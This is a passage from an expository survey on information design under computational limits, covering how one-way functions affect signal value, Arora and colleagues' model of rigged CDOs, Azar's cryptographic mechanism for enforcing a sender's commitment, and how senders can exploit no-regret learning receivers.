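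For a limited receiver, $x$ is worth much more than $f(x)$. If a correct answer to Soltanalian's question is worth 1, then $x$ is worth 1 and $f(x)$ is worth about 1/2, the same as no signal. An obvious repair is to allow only polynomial-time processing. If a fast algorithm turns one signal into another, a receiver with the first signal can run the algorithm and then act as they would have with the second. This correctly ranks $x$ above $f(x)$.

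It also means that processing can make a signal more valuable, which is impossible in Blackwell's ranking. Someone who works out $x$ from $f(x)$ and announces it greatly helps a computationally limited receiver, even though an unbounded receiver would learn nothing new.

Shannon's measure of information also treats the two signals alike and assigns $n$ bits to each. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures that depend on the observer's computing time. They consider every program $Q$ that runs within a time limit and assigns probabilities to the possible data $X$, and look for the one that minimises

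$$|Q| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{Q(X)}\right],$$

where $|Q|$ is the program's length in bits. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that the observer can learn. The second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A pseudorandom generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200 has output with at most 100 bits of Shannon entropy. For an observer with limited time, the output has about 200 bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best feasible description is "200 coin flips". The order of the data also matters to this observer, who can predict all of $f(x)$ after seeing $x$ but can't predict all of $x$ after seeing $f(x)$. The total Shannon entropy is the same in either order.

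These measures don't capture a signal's value to a particular receiver. Finzi and colleagues note that epiplexity doesn't account for whether the structure is relevant to any given task. Soltanalian's measure is tied to decisions. It is the number of bits someone must keep to answer a range of future questions. But it sets no limit on computing power, so it gives $n$ bits for both $x$ and $f(x)$. In a persuasion game, the relevant quantity is the payoff the receiver can get from the best rule they can compute.

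### When hiding is better than silence

A sender with more computing power than the receiver does not necessarily gain by hiding information. In the standard game the sender can already reveal as little as they like, and complexity seems to add nothing. The argument uses the revelation principle. Suppose a sender uses an intricate scheme and the receiver responds with the best rule they can compute. The sender could run that rule and announce only the action it picks. If the receiver could gain by replacing one announced action with another, they could have made the same replacement after running the original rule, so that rule wasn't the best they could compute. The announcements are therefore obedient, meaning that even an unbounded receiver does best to follow them, and both sides get the same payoffs as before.

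This argument assumes that the sender may choose any scheme and that there is a single receiver, who makes the best use of their computing power. Hiding can benefit the sender when either condition fails. The next two examples are also inferences, built from the games described earlier.

Suppose the law makes the prosecutor publish the truth but doesn't specify the form. To hide the truth from the judge, the prosecutor can pick a long random string $r$ and a random set of positions, and publish the set, $f(r)$ for a one-way function $f$, and one further bit. This bit is 1 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one, except that the prosecutor flips it if $r$ has an odd number of ones at those positions. Applying $f$ to the word "guilty" or "innocent" wouldn't hide the truth, because the judge could apply $f$ to both words and compare the results.

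A judge with unlimited computing power works out $r$, learns the truth and convicts 30 percent of the time. The report looks like noise to a judge with an ordinary computer, so the prosecutor can add the plain signal $g$ or $i$ from the original example and get a conviction rate just short of 60 percent.

Receivers may also differ in computing power. Suppose a manufacturer can make only one public announcement about a product that is faulty with probability 0.3. Customers buy the product unless it is more likely to be faulty than sound. Engineers want to repair it only if it is faulty. The manufacturer gets 1 if the customers buy and another 1 if the engineers decide correctly. If everybody understands the announcement, the manufacturer's expected payoff can't exceed 1.7, which it can get by saying nothing. If the announcement reveals whether the product is faulty, but only the engineers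 have enough computing power to decode it, the customers always buy, the engineers always decide correctly, and the payoff is 2.

### Booby-trapped derivatives

A seller can also gain by hiding its tampering, which has to look like honest construction. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) studies this in the market for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many loans and divides the income into tranches. The senior tranche is paid first, so it is the safest.

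Pools of this kind can protect buyers from sellers who know more than they do. The shorter version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, published in Communications of the ACM, gives an example with 100 mortgages, each of which pays \$1 million unless the borrower defaults. The bank sells a claim to the first \$80 million, called the senior tranche, and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent and the default rate is 15 percent instead of 10, the expected value of the whole pool falls by \$5 million, but that of the senior tranche falls by only about \$150,000. A buyer who suspects that the bank knows the true rate therefore risks little by buying the senior tranche. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a single tranched pool is the seller's best design in a model of this kind.

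Arora and colleagues consider a seller with too many assets for one pool. The assets fall into $N$ classes, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each asset in a good class defaults with probability 1/2, while every asset in a bad class, or "lemon", defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only that there are between 0 and $2n$ of them. The seller must put all the assets into $M$ products, each with $D$ assets from different classes. Everybody can see which classes each product contains. The simplest product, a binary CDO, pays a fixed amount if defaults stay below a threshold somewhat above $D/2$, and nothing otherwise.

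Suppose there are 100,000 classes, 2,000 of them lemons, and 10,000 products of 10,000 assets each, with the threshold at 5,250 defaults. If the seller allocates assets at random, a product gets about 200 lemons. It then averages 5,100 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 50, so only about one product in 800 fails. But a product with 800 lemons averages 5,400 defaults and will almost certainly fail. The 600 extra lemons, 6 percent of the product, are enough to make it worthless to the buyer. The seller keeps the money from the roughly 4,600 assets that still pay.

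The seller can therefore rig some of the products by concentrating lemons in them. An unbounded buyer can detect this without knowing which classes are bad, by checking every possible set of 2,000 classes to see whether it is over-represented in some group of products. A random allocation almost never contains such a pattern, so finding one exposes the seller. A bounded buyer cannot run this search because there are more than $10^{4000}$ sets to check.

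A buyer with limited computing power needs a shortcut. If we draw a link between each product and each class it contains, the trap is a group of $m$ products and $2n$ classes with unusually many links between them. The densest-subgraph assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random graph with such a planted group from one without it with any fixed advantage over guessing. Like the planted clique conjecture, it concerns typical graphs. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson had already proposed a similar assumption as a basis for encryption.

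The assumption covers only traps that are small enough to escape the algorithms known at the time. If $d$ is the number of lemons planted in each rigged product, one of its conditions is

$$\left(\frac{m d^2}{n}\right)^2 \ll \frac{M D^2}{N}.$$

A product fails once $d$ is a few times $\sqrt D$, so the seller can rig up to about $n\sqrt{M/N}$ products, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### What the trap costs buyers

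Take as the unit of money what a class would pay if none of its assets defaulted. Each product is then worth about $N/(2M)$. Multiplying this by the number of rigged products gives a cost of about $n\sqrt{N/M}$, again ignoring constants. For comparison, $2n$ lemon classes would cost someone who bought all the assets directly $n$, because each would otherwise pay 1/2 on average. The last column uses the same sizes as before:

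| Product | Random allocation | Rigged allocation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets sold directly | $n$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Binary CDO | $nN/(2M\sqrt D)$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ | $0.05n$ against $3.2n$ |
| Senior tranche | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ | $0.001n$ against $0.03n$ |
| CDO of binary CDOs | almost 0 | $N/4$ | needs a larger portfolio |

Binary CDOs should remove about 95 percent of the cost of the lemons, but they more than triple that cost when the seller rigs them. With ordinary tranches, buyers lose only the defaults beyond the threshold, so even a rigged portfolio is much safer than buying the assets directly. Computational limits reduce the benefit of ordinary tranches without reversing it. Arora and colleagues argue that the binary version still matters in practice, because even a small loss on a senior tranche can lead to a downgrade and a sudden fall in price. The worst case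 is a CDO built from binary CDOs, where rigging can destroy about half the portfolio's value.

The seller profits only if buyers pay as if the allocation were honest. Buyers who understand the model will expect a trap and offer less, and then a seller with few lemons suffers, because there is no known simple way to prove that a portfolio has no trap. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who values a dollar's worth of assets at 90 cents because they need cash. Buyers think up to 20 percent of the classes may be lemons, and the true figure is 10 percent. In this version each good class is worth one dollar, and asymmetric information costs the seller the following amounts:

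| Method of sale | Loss per class |
|---|---|
| Assets sold directly | 6.2 cents |
| One CDO with the best threshold | 1 cent |
| Many CDOs, unbounded buyers | 2.3 cents |
| Many CDOs, limited buyers | 8.5 cents |
| No sale | 9 cents |

The figures for many CDOs depend on assumed prices, but they show how the ability to hide tampering can hurt a seller. When buyers have limited computing power, this seller is barely better off than if they sold nothing. They would benefit from cryptography that made tampering impossible.

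### Whether the trap would stay hidden

The formulas describe what happens as portfolios grow, but they leave out constants that can determine whether a buyer finds the trap. In the example with 2,000 lemon classes, two honest products have about 1,000 classes in common, with a standard deviation of 28. Two rigged products have about 1,180 in common, because each contains 800 of the same 2,000 lemons. An overlap this large is more than six standard deviations above the average and is unlikely to occur by chance even once among the 50 million pairs of products. An ordinary computer can compare all the pairs, so the buyer would find the trap.

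Arora and colleagues describe this test, and their assumption rules out traps that the test detects, but only up to constant factors. They also say that most of their asymptotic effects are significant for sizes in the thousands, but this example suggests that binary CDOs need considerably larger portfolios before a seller can hide a trap worth close to $3.2n$.

Better algorithms are another risk. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest assumption consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and they accept that any improvement in those algorithms would shrink the trap a seller can hide.

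Readers raised other objections in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. One pointed out that nobody had worked out the running times for real products, and that an approximate price might be good enough. If the assumption holds, approximation doesn't help, because any fast pricing method must give nearly the same answer, on average, for honest and rigged portfolios, and so must be badly wrong about at least one of them. On running times, Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, agreed that they had not thoroughly studied derivatives on the market. But Barak expected real-world complications to make detection harder, and noted that buyers relied on simple simulations, which would miss the rigging.

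It would be difficult to test the theory on past data. Sellers' trades were not public, and rigged products may be hard to identify even after the losses. In the simplest model they are easy to identify afterwards, because every asset in a lemon class defaults. But if good classes have default rates anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, and bad ones between 50 and 80 percent, half of the good classes look just like bad ones. Under a related hardness assumption, buyers may be able to tell that something is wrong but not which products the seller rigged.

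In the model of Arora and colleagues, the seller can cheat even though the full contents of every product are public. The best-known allegation of rigging from the financial crisis involved ordinary secrecy rather than computational difficulty. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let Paulson, an investor betting against a derivative called Abacus, help select bad mortgages for it. The buyers didn't know how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and according to the article in Communications of the ACM, they lost almost \$1 billion within months.

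### Designs that resist tampering

The trap works because the product depends on a count of defaults, and the seller can change the result of that count by controlling about $\sqrt D$ of the $D$ assets. Arora and colleagues suggest products that depend on defaults in some other way, so that a seller would have to plant many more lemons, leaving a pattern that known algorithms can find.

The product could pay out if the number of defaults is even. A single good asset, which defaults with probability 1/2, would then keep the chance of payment at 1/2, so planting lemons would gain the seller nothing unless every asset were a lemon. But such a product makes little commercial sense, because an extra default can turn a loss into a gain. A seller who can influence the last loan to be settled would also control the payout.

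A more plausible design divides the assets into groups of three, takes the majority outcome in each group, and repeats the process on the results until one remains. With 6,561 assets, a seller would need to fix roughly 256 to influence the final result, compared with about 81 for a simple count. Under this design, buyers could find the trap once they knew which assets had defaulted, and a contract could impose a penalty for it.

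Another solution is to determine the allocation with random numbers from a trusted public source, rather than letting the seller choose it. This works in the model, but real sellers often have to satisfy other constraints when they put a pool together, so a purely random allocation may not be possible.

### Changing only the program

Liu leaves open whether a sender could make a signal harder to interpret by rewriting only the program that generates it, without changing any likelihood. The one-way example changes the signals themselves, because the receiver sees $f(x)$ instead of $x$. The two are equivalent in Blackwell's ranking but have different tables of likelihoods. The example therefore gives a positive answer to Liu's question only if relabelling the signals counts as changing the representation.

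If the signals must stay the same and there are only a few of them, the sender can't achieve much by rewriting the program. Liu's sampling result shows that a receiver can run the program many times and do nearly as well on average as an unbounded receiver, however obscure the code is. The sender could hide only differences that hardly affect the receiver's payoff, or the meaning of signals that hardly ever occur.

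With many possible signals, rewriting the program can greatly change how much the judge can learn. This is an inference from standard cryptography, and Liu does not give the construction. The construction uses a trapdoor permutation, a one-way permutation that anyone with a secret key can easily reverse. Suppose the prosecutor uses one as the function $f$ in the coded report. One program picks $r$ at random and computes $f(r)$. Another picks $f(r)$ at random and computes $r$ with the secret key, which is written into its code. Since $f$ only rearranges strings, both programs produce the same reports with the same probabilities. A judge who has the second program can copy the key and read every report, but if the permutation is secure, a judge who has only the first cannot do appreciably better than guessing.

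The prosecutor can therefore make the reports unreadable without changing them, by publishing the first program instead of the second. But this works only because the reports were designed to be unreadable without a key, so it doesn't show that a credit-rating agency could conceal what its ratings mean by rewriting an ordinary program.

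## Cryptography as a replacement for the sender's promise

Cryptography can stop a judge from reading what the prosecutor knows. It also offers a way to enforce the prosecutor's commitment, by stopping the prosecutor from reading the signal on its way to the judge. A committed prosecutor has to release whatever signal the scheme draws. Publishing the scheme's source code does not guarantee this, because a prosecutor who sees the signal first can withhold it if it is unfavourable.

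### How suppression changes what a signal means

Suppose every signal the prosecutor releases carries a certificate proving that the published scheme generated it from the true state. The scheme still returns $g$ for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. If the judge knows there is only one draw, the prosecutor gains nothing by withholding $i$, because the judge can infer $i$ from the silence.

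The prosecutor does better by secretly drawing again after an $i$. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, calls this kind of selection grinding. With two draws, an innocent defendant gets at least one $g$ with probability $1-(4/7)^2 = 33/49$, so

$$\Pr(\text{guilty}\mid g \text{ released}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\times 33/49}\approx 0.39.$$

The certificate is genuine, but $g$ no longer means an even chance of guilt. A judge who still assumes even odds convicts 77 percent of defendants, and a judge who suspects the second draw acquits everybody. With unlimited draws, every defendant eventually gets a certified $g$, so it gives the judge no information about guilt.

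A stricter investigation can offset the selection. If the judge knows that the prosecutor will draw twice, the prosecutor can use a scheme that returns $g$ for only 24 percent of innocent defendants. A single honest draw of $g$ would then put the probability of guilt at 64 percent. Picking the better of two draws lowers this to 50 percent, and the conviction rate is 60 percent again. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, prove that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can always make such an adjustment, even if the receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender can run, as long as the sender can run at least one. But this outcome is only one possible equilibrium, and it requires the receiver to expect the right amount of selection.

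Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic. In their model, the result of the first experiment is public, but the sender can then run more experiments in private and hide their results. The prosecutor can still get 60 percent in some equilibrium, because the judge already convicts after $g$ and is certain of innocence after $i$.

When the receiver has three actions, the sender may not be able to get the commitment payoff. In an example adapted from Dai and colleagues, a firm is sound with probability 1/6. Investors put in \$2 million if the probability that it is sound is at least 1/3, \$3 million if it is at least 2/3, and otherwise nothing. The firm's best scheme passes every sound firm and 40 percent of unsound ones, which raises \$1 million on average. But a firm that has passed can gain by running a private test that reveals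 the truth and publishing the result only if it is good. Investors who suspect this will put the probability that a firm is sound below 1/3 if it has passed and published nothing more, and won't invest in it. Dai and colleagues prove that in cases like this no equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver knows the number, the sender can run that many meaningless experiments and publish them all, which proves that it has withheld no results.

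### Hiding the draw from the sender

Azar's solution is to let the receiver see the signal without showing it to the sender. The mechanism works as follows:

1. It draws the state from the prior and shows it to the sender.
2. The sender chooses whether to continue. A refusal is public and ends the process.
3. If the sender continues, the mechanism draws a signal from the published scheme and gives it to the receiver with a certificate.
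4. The sender learns nothing about the signal beyond what the state already implies.

A prosecutor with an innocent defendant knows only that $g$ has a 3/7 chance, so he can't withhold $i$ without giving up that chance. The judge takes part in every run, so the prosecutor can't secretly draw another signal. Refusing whenever the defendant is innocent would not help, because the judge would take a refusal as proof of innocence.

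The prosecutor's example doesn't require this much protection, since a single draw and a judge who notices when the prosecutor stays silent would be enough. Hiding the signal matters more when silence can have an innocent explanation, as in Azar's main application, bank stress tests. The sender is a regulator, the receivers are depositors, and the state is a bank's balance sheet. Full disclosure can set off a run, while secrecy removes the pressure on weak banks. The regulator may therefore want a test that is partly random.

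Suppose 30 percent of banks are weak, and depositors withdraw their money if a bank is more likely to be weak than sound. To discourage risky lending, the regulator announces a test that passes every sound bank and fails a random half of the weak ones. But once a bank has failed the test, the regulator would rather avoid a run. If 30 percent of tests produce no result for innocent reasons, such as missing data, the regulator can withhold every failing result. A bank with no result is then weak with probability 48 percent, so depositors stay and the test does not discourage risky lending.

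With Azar's mechanism, the regulator knows which banks are weak but not which of them drew a fail. If the regulator refused to continue for every weak bank, a bank with no result would have a 59 percent chance of being weak, and depositors would withdraw. The regulator could still protect some banks by refusing to continue for up to 4/7 of the weak ones, so the mechanism only limits the manipulation.

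### Secure two-party computation

A trusted mediator could run this mechanism, but the parties may not have one. Secure two-party computation replaces the mediator with an exchange of encrypted messages. It lets two parties calculate something from their private inputs so that each learns only their own result. For example, two firms could find out which of them pays higher wages without revealing any figures. To prove that such a protocol is secure, cryptographers show that a fast algorithm, given only a party's own input and result, could produce a fake record of the exchange that is computationally indistinguishable from that party's real one. This means the messages gave that party nothing else they could use.

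A basic building block is oblivious transfer, in which the receiver reads one of the sender's two messages without learning the other or revealing which one they chose. Suppose the sender has a secret bit $x$, the receiver has a secret bit $y$, and the receiver should learn only whether both are 1. The sender offers 0 as message 0 and $x$ as message 1, and the receiver reads message $y$. In a longer calculation this result may have to stay secret too, so the sender scrambles both messages with the same random bit. Neither party then knows the result, but they could recover it together. Any efficient program breaks down into simple steps of this kind, and further checks guard against cheating.

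### Why the two are equivalent

Azar proves that what the paper calls receiver-private certified persuasion is equivalent in cryptographic power to secure two-party computation, meaning that each can be used to build the other. The proof uses random oblivious transfer, in which the sender gets two random strings, $X_0$ and $X_1$, and the receiver gets a random bit $B$ and the string $X_B$.

To build this from persuasion, Azar takes the pair $(X_0, X_1)$ as the state. The signalling scheme picks a bit $B$ at random and sends the signal $(B, X_B)$. The receiver learns nothing about the other string, because the mechanism reveals only the signal. The sender sees both strings but doesn't learn $B$, because the mechanism hides the signal from them. One run of the mechanism is therefore a random oblivious transfer.

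In the other direction, the first step is to let the receiver choose. Suppose the sender has messages $M_0$ and $M_1$, and the receiver wants $M_b$. After a random transfer, the receiver sends $d = b \oplus B$, where $\oplus$ means adding bits and keeping only the remainder after division by 2. The sender doesn't know $B$, so $d$ reveals nothing about $b$. The sender replies with

$$C_0 = M_d\oplus X_0,\qquad C_1=M_{1\oplus d}\oplus X_1.$$

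The receiver can decode only $C_B$, and adding $X_B$ to it gives $M_{B\oplus d}=M_b$. For example, a receiver who holds $X_1 = 011$ and wants $M_0 = 110$ sends $d=1$. The sender's second string is $C_1 = 110\oplus 011 = 101$, and adding $X_1 = 011$ to it gives 110.

Results from the 1980s show that oblivious transfer is enough for any efficient two-party computation. If fast algorithms can sample from the prior and the signalling scheme, Azar's mechanism is such a computation, so the sender and receiver can run it themselves.

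Azar concludes that cryptography is necessary whenever the sender must be unable to change the signal, but the proof supports a narrower claim because it relies on a scheme designed for the purpose. Full disclosure doesn't require hiding anything from the sender, since a sender who knows the state already knows the signal. Arieli and Stewart also show that a sender can sometimes get the commitment payoff without such hiding.

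Two parties with unlimited computing power cannot carry out oblivious transfer just by exchanging messages, so they cannot run Azar's mechanism without outside help. Limits on computation make the commitment payoff attainable here, because a sender who could break the encryption could go back to suppressing bad signals. In most of the problems discussed so far, these limits instead make good schemes hard to find or signals hard to interpret. The known protocols rely on unproven assumptions that would all be false if P equalled NP, such as the difficulty of factoring or, for protection against quantum computers, of certain lattice problems.

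### What the protocol cannot enforce

Azar shows that if both sides follow the protocol, their expected payoffs are almost exactly those of the standard model. But the sender may not want to take part after seeing the state. In the investment example, a sound firm would rather refuse and show investors its audited accounts, which would raise \$3 million instead of \$2 million. Only unsound firms would then use the mechanism, so investors would ignore a pass. The average amount raised would fall from \$1 million to \$500,000. To prevent this, the commitment would also have to cover anything the sender might disclose outside the protocol.

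The protocol also needs a true state to work from. In the formal model the mechanism draws the state itself, but a real bank already has a balance sheet. Azar proposes that the bank lock in its figures cryptographically and that an auditor or regulator authenticate them before the protocol uses them. If the auditor approves false figures, the protocol will still run correctly, but the signal will be based on those false figures.

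Corrao and Dai (2023), in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*, study a mediator who commits to a rule but cannot check what the sender reports. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the mediator achieves the full persuasion payoff only when cheap talk already does. Without authentication, the prosecutor would report every defendant as guilty, and the judge would acquit them all.

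Drakopoulos, Mulvany and Lo (2024) propose making the sender pay the mediator different amounts for different signals, which can give the sender a reason to report truthfully. This can't help the prosecutor. A prosecutor values a conviction equally whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a fee large enough to remove the temptation to lie would cancel the whole benefit of a conviction.

The theorem covers a single receiver, but a stress test has many depositors. The protocol could post the result publicly, but someone independent of the regulator would have to run the receiver's side. Another obstacle is that drawing from complicated distributions by secure computation takes several rounds of messages and a lot of computation, as Hubáček and Yeo note in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*. They study a less demanding method for other games, in which a public program on a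 blockchain draws recommended actions and holds the players' deposits. An ordinary public program could not run a stress test this way, because everyone would see the balance sheet it used.

### Replacing the mediator in other games

Cryptographers had already used secure computation to replace a mediator in games where both players act. In the game of Chicken, each player either yields or dares. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing. A mediator can pick at random one of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields, and privately tell each player what to do. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare, and so expects 2.5 from either action. A player told to dare gets 5, the highest payoff. Neither gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and each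 player expects 10/3. Without the mediator, the best equilibrium with equal payoffs is to toss a public coin to decide who dares, which gives each player 3 on average.

The mediator's advice has to be private, because a player told to yield would dare if they knew the other had also been told to yield. Imre Bárány proved that two players with unlimited computing power cannot in general achieve such payoffs just by talking first. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed that players limited to polynomial time can achieve them by using secure computation to draw the advice. In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen later proved conversely that a method that worked for every correlated equilibrium would give a protocol for oblivious transfer. Azar's theorem is a similar equivalence for persuasion.

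Urbano and Vila (2002), in *Computational Complexity and Communication*, had the same aim as Dodis and colleagues and wanted to make profitable deviations too complicated to compute. Their *Computationally restricted unmediated talk under incomplete information* (2004) extended the approach to games with private information. But according to Hubáček and colleagues, Teague (2008) showed in *Problems With Coordination in Two-Player Games* that their original approach was flawed.

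These protocols must also handle a player who learns their own advice first and stops before the other player learns theirs. In the protocol of Dodis and colleagues, the other player then responds with the action that holds the cheater to the lowest payoff. In Chicken this means daring, which leaves the cheater with at most 1. The threat is believable because daring is the best response to a player who yields. Hubáček and colleagues show that in some larger games, every punishment strong enough to deter cheating would also hurt the player who carries it out, so no protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. A judge who acquits after the prosecutor refuses to continue doesn't face this problem, because acquitting is the judge's best response.

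## Receivers who learn from repeated interaction

Azar's protocol enforces the sender's promise, but the receiver still has to know the scheme and work out what its signals mean. A judge who hears thousands of cases from the same prosecutor may not need to do either. If the truth comes out after each case, the judge can keep a separate record for each signal and use an algorithm that favours the verdicts that have done well. The judge doesn't need a prior, Bayes' rule or any knowledge of how the prosecutor investigates, so this approach suits a receiver with little computing power.

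Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study how well a sender can do against a receiver who learns from repeated interaction. The sender in their model does not commit to a scheme and can change it every round, even when the sender already knows how the receiver will respond to each signal. Whether this freedom helps the sender depends on which mistakes the receiver's algorithm avoids.

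### Regret and swap regret

Suppose a market is equally likely to rise or fall each day. A broker knows which will happen and sends a client a signal. The client then buys a hedge that pays a little if the market falls, buys shares, or leaves the money in cash. The broker earns nothing from the hedge or the shares, but bets any cash on a rise and takes the gain or loss.

| | Hedge | Shares | Cash |
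|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, market falls | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Broker, market rises | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Client, market falls | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| Client, market rises | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the client gets the same signal eight days in a row. The market falls on the first four days and rises on the last four. The client holds the hedge for the first four days and cash for the last four, and earns 0.4. Holding cash or shares throughout would have earned 0, and holding the hedge throughout would have lost 3.6.

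Regret compares the client's earnings with those of the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$R=\max_{a}\sum_t u(a,\omega_t)-\sum_t u(a_t,\omega_t)=0-0.4=-0.4.$$

By this measure the client did well. Swap regret allows a more detailed comparison, in which a rule $d$ replaces each action with another wherever it occurred:

$$R_{\text{swap}}=\max_{d}\sum_t\bigl[u(d(a_t),\omega_t)-u(a_t,\omega_t)\bigr].$$

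Here the best rule keeps the hedge and replaces cash with shares, which would have earned 4 more. The client's swap regret is therefore 4, although the regret is negative.

A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows, whatever the sender does. A no-swap-regret algorithm does the same for swap regret. Lin and Chen allow a different comparison for each signal, and the receiver can meet either standard by running a separate copy of a known algorithm for each one. With $n$ actions and $K$ signals, regret then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{nKT}$, and swap regret at most in proportion to $n\sqrt{KT}$.

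### What the sender can earn

Let $V^*$ be the sender's best payoff in the standard one-shot game with commitment. Suppose the sender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, every state has probability at least $\mu_{\min}$, and for each action there is some belief at which it beats all the others by at least $G$. Lin and Chen prove that, once $T$ is large enough, a sender facing a no-regret learner can earn an average of at least

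$$V^*-4\sqrt{\frac{1+2/\mu_{\min}}{G}\cdot\frac{R}{T}},$$

and that a sender facing a no-swap-regret learner can never average more than

$$V^*+\frac{2\,(1+2/\mu_{\min})}{G}\cdot\frac{R_{\text{swap}}}{T}.$$

The sender can reach the lower bound by using the same signalling scheme in every round. They need to know only a bound on the receiver's regret, not the receiver's learning algorithm.

Repetition can replace commitment. A prosecutor who cannot commit gets no convictions from a perfectly rational judge, but a learning judge responds to the record, so the prosecutor can build a record that makes $g$ worth following.

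The two bounds differ in form because a learner's mistakes can be concentrated where they hurt the sender most. Suppose the judge's average regret is $\delta$ per case. If the prosecutor sends $g$ with probability $0.6-x$, a judge who convicts after $g$ gains $x$ per case over one who always acquits. A judge with average regret $\delta$ can therefore acquit after a fraction $\delta/x$ of these signals, which leaves a conviction rate of

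$$(0.6-x)\left(1-\frac{\delta}{x}\right).$$

The prosecutor's best choice is $x=\sqrt{0.6\,\delta}$, which guarantees $0.6-2\sqrt{0.6\,\delta}+\delta$. For $\delta = 0.001$ this is 55.2 percent, so a tiny average regret can lower the prosecutor's payoff by almost five percentage points. With a swap regret of 0.001 per case, the prosecutor can get at most 60.1 percent.

A judge whose regret grows like $2\sqrt T$ needs four million cases to bring average regret down to 0.001 per case. After that many cases, the general formula would guarantee the prosecutor only 25 percent, a much weaker guarantee than this calculation gives. The formula is useful for showing how the loss shrinks, but it gives little indication of how many rounds a real sender would need.

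### Exploiting a learner in two phases

Many popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is much lower than another's. One example is multiplicative weights, which keeps a score for each action and adjusts it after every round. A sender can sometimes get a much higher payoff with these learners than with a perfect Bayesian.

In the one-shot game the broker can't expect to earn anything, so $V^*=0$. A rational client leaves money in cash only if a rise is no more likely than a fall, and the expected value of the broker's gamble is then at most zero.

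Now suppose the client sees a red or green signal on each of 4,000 days and picks whichever action has the highest total payoff so far for that colour. For the first 2,000 days the broker sends red when the market will fall and green when it will rise. The client learns to hold the hedge after red and shares after green, and the broker earns nothing. With about 1,000 signals of each colour, the client's record looks like this:

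| Total payoff after 2,000 days | Hedge | Shares | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Green | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The broker then swaps the colours, so that red means a rise. The hedge loses 1 on each red day, and its total falls to zero after 100 of them. Shares would now be the right choice after red, but their total is still around −900, so the client moves to cash and stays there for the remaining 900 red days. The market rises on each of those days, and the broker earns 2 each time. After green, the client keeps buying shares until the end, because the earlier profits run out only then. The broker makes 1,800 in all, or 0.45 a day.

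This is Lin and Chen's example with a story added and one payoff corrected. Their proof uses a sender payoff of 0 when the receiver takes the middle action in the first state, but their table lists −2, which would eliminate the gain. As the hedge's payoff shrinks, the sender's average payoff approaches 0.5 per round.

The client earned zero and has no regret. Over the whole period, each colour came before as many rises as falls, so no fixed choice for either colour would have earned more. But choosing shares instead whenever the client had chosen cash after red would have earned another 900.

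Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found this two-phase strategy in repeated games without signals, generalising work by Braverman and co-authors on selling to a buyer who learns how to bid. In their example, the exploiting player's own actions serve as the market, so that player can make it "fall" for the first half of the game and "rise" for the second, earning an average of 1 per round. The broker can't move the market and can only change what the signals mean. One of the two colours always earns the broker nothing, so the broker's average is half as large.

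Against a mean-based learner, each of the exploiting player's actions moves the learner's running totals in a known direction. Deng and colleagues reduce the search for the player's best strategy to the problem of steering these totals, but they leave open whether anyone can compute the solution.

### Why low swap regret protects the receiver

To see why the broker's strategy fails against a no-swap-regret client, we can group the days by the signal $s$ and the client's action $a$. For each pair $(s,a)$, let $\mu_{s,a}$ be the distribution of rises and falls on those days. The average of these distributions, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the prior. They are therefore Bayes plausible, so some one-shot scheme with the pairs as its signals produces these beliefs.

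If swap regret is low, the client could not have gained much by switching from action $a$ to another action after signal $s$, so $a$ is nearly a best response to $\mu_{s,a}$. The broker's long-run average is therefore the same as from a one-shot scheme with a client who nearly best responds, which cannot be much more than $V^*$. This argument does not depend on the order of the days, so changing the scheme over time gains the broker almost nothing.

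Low regret guarantees less, because it only compares the client's total payoff on red days with the payoff from using one action on all of them. In the example, the market rose every time the client saw red and held cash. Cash is a bad response to a certain rise, but the hedge's profits on earlier red days had offset its later losses, so the total looked acceptable.

Deng and colleagues prove that ordinary no-regret algorithms are enough to protect learners with only two actions. A judge, for example, can replace verdicts in only three ways: always convict, always acquit, or reverse every verdict. The gain from reversing every verdict is the sum of the gains from the other two, so it is small if both of those are small. A judge who runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each signal therefore also has low swap regret, and no prosecutor can push the long-run conviction rate appreciably above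 60 percent.

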